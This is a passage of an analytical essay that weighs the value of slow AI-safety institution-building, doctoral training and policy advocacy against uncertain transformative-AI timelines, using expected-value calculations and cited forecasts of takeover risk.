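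In the formula, finishing every institution two years sooner would have the same effect as delaying AI by two years. In practice, a delay helps all the institutions at once, while nobody can bring an institution due in 2028 forward to 2026. But the calculation assumes that people keep building institutions at the same pace during the delay. If the pressure eases and each institution finishes a year late, half of the extra time is lost.

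## What slow institution-building is worth if transformative AI may come first

Even with a two-year slowdown, an institution due in 2036 would have only a 27% chance of being in time on the short-timelines curve. That doesn't settle whether to start building it. A project's expected value depends on how likely each arrival date is and on how much the project would achieve in each case:

V = Σ P(T = t) × A(t),

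where T is the arrival year, as before, and A(t) is what the project achieves if transformative AI arrives in year t.

Suppose someone starting in January 2027 has to choose between a two-year project, such as a training course for regulators, and a ten-year one, such as a set of doctoral programmes. Assume for now that a project achieves nothing unless it finishes before transformative AI arrives. The sum then reduces to the chance of finishing in time multiplied by the value of the finished project. If the doctoral programmes would achieve five times as much as the course, the three curves from the earlier examples give these results:

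| Curve | Course in time | Programmes in time | Value of course | Value of programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (November forecast) | 35% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Short | 75% | 20% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Longer | 95% | 65% | 0.95 | 3.25 |

The ten-year project comes out ahead on every curve, even when it has only a 10% chance of being in time. To match the two-year course, it has to achieve about 1.5 times as much on the longer curve, 3.75 times on the short one and 3.5 times on the fastest. The multiple is slightly lower on the fastest curve than on the short one because very early AI also makes the course less likely to be in time. The factor of five is invented, though, and would be the hardest number to estimate in practice.

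### Early arrival and crowded fields

The example also assumes that a finished project achieves the same amount whenever AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explains why it probably wouldn't. He writes the value of a little extra work on a problem X as

v(X) = p(X) × m(X),

where p(X) is the chance that we will face the problem and m(X) is the chance that the extra work solves it. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so he assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of all the work people do on it. An extra hour then matters less the more hours everyone else puts in. If AI comes early, other people have less time to contribute, so each hour counts for more.

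Cotton-Barratt compared the value of direct work on two scenarios, human-level AI within 20 years and human-level AI 20 to 70 years away, using guesses from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by this estimate direct work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is less likely.

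He also modelled work that mainly attracts more work, which is closer to building a field. In that model, the late scenario came out ahead by about 1.5 to one. He thought the truth lay between the two models and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts. The guesses varied widely. One colleague thought the late scenario would receive only 1.4 times as much work, which would reverse the first result if the other medians stayed the same.

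### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) updates this kind of analysis. It uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time. This measure deliberately excludes how likely each arrival time is, so a reader still has to multiply the results by forecast probabilities.

The note, from January 2026, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

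- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Takeoff is fast, governments have barely adopted AI, and people working on safety have more money than they can spend well in the time left.
- **End of 2035.** An American developer probably still leads, but there is a substantial chance that China does. Governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better, and takeoff is probably slower.
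- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. People understand the problem much better, but the safety community may have little influence over whoever is building the AI.

Forethought separates work that makes an AI takeover less likely from work that improves the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing a coup that uses AI. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future without one would be good, so the two authors each estimated the value of that future on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. They did this by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious failures of reflection and bargaining.

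| AI research automated by | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both authors put 2035 highest. (The first author's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) The 2027 figure is lower mainly because a handful of people might seize power during a fast takeoff, and the 2045 figure is lower mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

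On these numbers, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve the larger cut in the 2027 scenario, since an early arrival leaves little time to train anyone else. Funders, however, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years, whereas a slower takeoff might let them pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that people can still control.

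The note therefore concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, with direct workers aiming at the early end of that range and funders at the late end. Work on improving the future probably has the most leverage if full automation takes more than ten years.

Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The authors describe many of their inputs as guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the best futures on short timelines. They consider the numbers less important than the idea of counting what preventing a takeover would save.

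Two to ten years from January 2026 is 2028 to 2036, a range that includes all three maturity dates still ahead in the fairness comparison. A safety institution that takes until 2036 to mature would miss most of the period when work against takeover can make the most difference. An institution that helps a country govern AI well, or prevents abuses of power, is more worth building in the late scenarios.

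The advice to funders is also compatible with spending soon, because an institution that has to work by 2035 may need most of its money in the next few years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how fast funders should spend, and generally favours spending more now. With a median AGI date of 2030, its best schedule beats a constant one by at least 12% to 39%, depending on how hard the problem is. With a median of 2050, the gain is between about 2% and 12%. The model handles research by other people poorly, which matters most on long timelines.

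### Whether to spend six years on a doctorate

Students face a smaller version of the same choice. In early 2023 a careers adviser argued that whether to do a doctorate depends much more on how well it suits the person than on AI timelines. The adviser used a Metaculus forecast that gave a 41% chance of AGI arriving after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that AI already met the question's definition. Excluding the 9%, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value, even if work after AGI is worthless. A doctorate would then be worth the delay if it multiplied someone's impact by a little over two.

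This calculation covers only whether the career starts before AGI, not how long it lasts. If AGI came in 2032, someone who started in 2023 would get nine years of work and someone who started in 2029 would get three, so the calculation understates the loss from a pure delay. But a doctorate isn't a pure delay, because doctoral students do research, sometimes important research, and a beginner who skips the degree also spends a couple of years learning the basics.

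The main reply was that early work is worth more in a growing field. If the field grows by 10–20% a year, recruiting people one year earlier is worth 10–20% more. The critic estimated that a year of such work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of it a decade later. Steady growth of 10–20% would make it worth only 2.6 to 6.2 times as much, so the higher estimates require faster growth at first, which the critic expected. Some research steps must also happen in order, so 100 people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten years.

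The adviser accepted the point but thought other effects worked against it. A doctorate mostly replaces someone's least productive years, and people working shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. If most of a field's growth comes from beginners, experienced people become more valuable because beginners need direction. This argument looks stronger now that AI safety is so short of supervisors. Leaving a doctorate is also easier than getting into one, although a student who waits for clear evidence of short timelines may get it too late to switch.

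Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* tests a shorter degree, a two-year master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. It assumes that the degree makes someone 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, someone who skips the degree gets seven years of work done before then. Someone who takes it works for five years, each worth 1.4 years without the degree, which gives the same total.

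The tie breaks once the calculation uses a range of dates. Multiplier uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. It then weights each period by how much difference one person could make, giving earlier periods more weight on the grounds that an early crisis would have fewer people working on it and be easier to prepare for.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
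|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the multipliers, the student gives up the 15% before 2029 and gains 40% of the following 45%, or 18%, so the degree is the better choice. With them, the student gives up 44% and gains about 17%, so the degree is clearly the worse choice.

The multipliers come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier says they may be totally wrong. The answer is also very sensitive to them, since the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the next eight years. To favor the degree, a student who doubts the multiplier of three would have to believe that early work counts for barely more than later work.

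*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* offers a simpler method. A person writes a plan for AGI in 2027, one for 2032 and one for 2042, estimates how much each would reduce the risk, weights that estimate by the chance of AGI arriving that year, and follows the plan with the highest score. Someone who could do little by 2027 might therefore sensibly train for 2042, even if they think AGI is more likely in 2027. By its own account, the post took 30 minutes to write, after a few hours of thought.

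The method's weakness is that it scores each plan only in the scenario it was written for. Suppose a student gives the three dates chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. The 2042 plan would achieve 4 units in 2042 and nothing earlier, so it scores 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. The 2032 plan would achieve 2 units in 2032, so it scores 0.35 × 2 = 0.7. But if the 2032 plan would also achieve 3 units by 2042, its expected value is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.45, and the method wrongly favors the 2042 plan. Commenters on the post add that some researchers have made useful contributions within their first year, and that a plan is worth more if it produces evidence about whether to change course.

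Some people in AI policy advise against pursuing any credential that takes years to earn. One argument from August 2026 is that the next one to four years will be critical, and that most of a person's impact will come in a few short, unpredictable periods, as it did for people who worked on the pandemic in March 2020. On this view, a six-year doctorate makes little sense, and a motivated newcomer can become a leading expert on a narrow policy question in about 12 months. The argument's examples are people who succeeded, so they are weak evidence of a typical newcomer's chances. Regulators also still need some people with deep technical training, and a field in which nobody trains for six years would run out of them if transformative AI arrived late.

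A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought gives another reason for most people to focus on short timelines: work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. This is probably right for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. It is less true of institutions, because nobody can make up for ten missing years of training in a single year.

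### What an unfinished institution can do

So far an institution that isn't finished in time has counted for nothing, which is too harsh. Suppose the ten-year project instead delivers a fifth of its value every two years, as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived. On the short curve, the share of its value it can expect to deliver is

0.2 × (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.27 + 0.20) = 0.41,

about double the 0.20 it gets if only the finished version counts. On the longer curve the share rises from 0.65 to 0.80. Partial value therefore matters most when timelines are short, and the best way to improve a slow project may be to make it useful sooner.

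*Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now* describes a hypothetical local group that spends two years developing its programmes, two years scaling up and five years running at full size. Its members then need five years to become capable researchers and do five years of research, so the last of them finish after 19 years. Someone who joined in the first year, however, could be doing useful research by the seventh. A commenter on the post thought outreach to undergraduates would be worthless if AGI were five years away, but didn't think the same of outreach to officials and established researchers.

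An unfinished institution can also advise during a crisis. Another commenter suggested preparing good arguments and materials so that if a sudden advance causes a panic, the panic leads to something useful. In March 2020, some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans that almost nobody had needed before. A safety institute with 20 good staff and no legal powers could play a similar role if officials already know to call it.

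If transformative AI arrives late, the early work will already be in place. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls that he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. The book had time to influence many people who now work on those risks. He also remembers Allan Dafoe describing AI governance about ten years ago, when Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose to mention these successes, so they show only that slow work begun under this uncertainty can succeed.

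If transformative AI arrives late, institutions built today may also be poorly suited to the conditions at the time. By 2035 different companies could lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and the public might have stopped listening to people whose early warnings didn't come true. Staff who know how to evaluate an unfamiliar system would still be useful, but an agreement for access to one of today's companies might not be. That favours spending on people and general methods over arrangements that depend on a particular developer.

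Some institutions, such as a licensing scheme, have no value until they are complete. An AI regulator that enforced its rules as poorly as New York enforced its hiring law could do harm by making a dangerous model look approved. Its founders can reduce this risk by giving the new institution small tasks it can complete, such as publishing test results, before asking it to certify anything.

### Research or political will

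All of this assumes that AI safety mainly lacks knowledge and trained people. In mid-2026 the head of an advocacy think tank argued that it mainly lacks political will. On this view, governments and companies already know of many useful measures but don't adopt them, so another decade of research would mostly produce more advice that officials would ignore.

Some evidence supports this. In one group's ratings of how well AI companies manage risk, the best company scores 35%, but a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. The United States still does not require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a cheap precaution against engineered pandemics. By one estimate, American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI explicitly raised existential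 risk. Greenblatt estimated that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, though he later raised the 7% to 19%.

The person making the argument runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and says readers should discount the argument for that reason. The ratings also support both sides. Political will could raise the best company's rating from 35% to 59%, but the remaining 41 points would require things no company does yet, some of which may need more research.

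The argument appeared shortly before the Hugging Face attack became public, and it included a prediction that incidents wouldn't be clear enough to make policymakers take notice. Since then, Australia has promised a law, and AI has become an important issue for many American voters. Political will therefore seems less scarce than the argument implied, or at least quicker to appear after a shock, though President Trump still opposes binding rules.

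The shortage of institutions also becomes more obvious as political will grows. A parliament can quickly vote to create jobs for evaluators and auditors, but the vote can't supply people who know how to do the work.

The argument is more persuasive about where to put the next few people. The proposal is to move from 3.6 researchers per advocate to about one, or even to three advocates per researcher. Someone who already understands the risks can start talking to officials within months, so advocacy suits short timelines much better than a doctorate does. AI may soon do much of the research, but it offers little help with advocacy, because a minister usually needs to hear the same warning several times, from people who don't work together, before acting on it. Repeating the warning for years takes organisations with steady funding and staff who stay, so advocacy at the proposed scale would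 itself require some slow institution-building.
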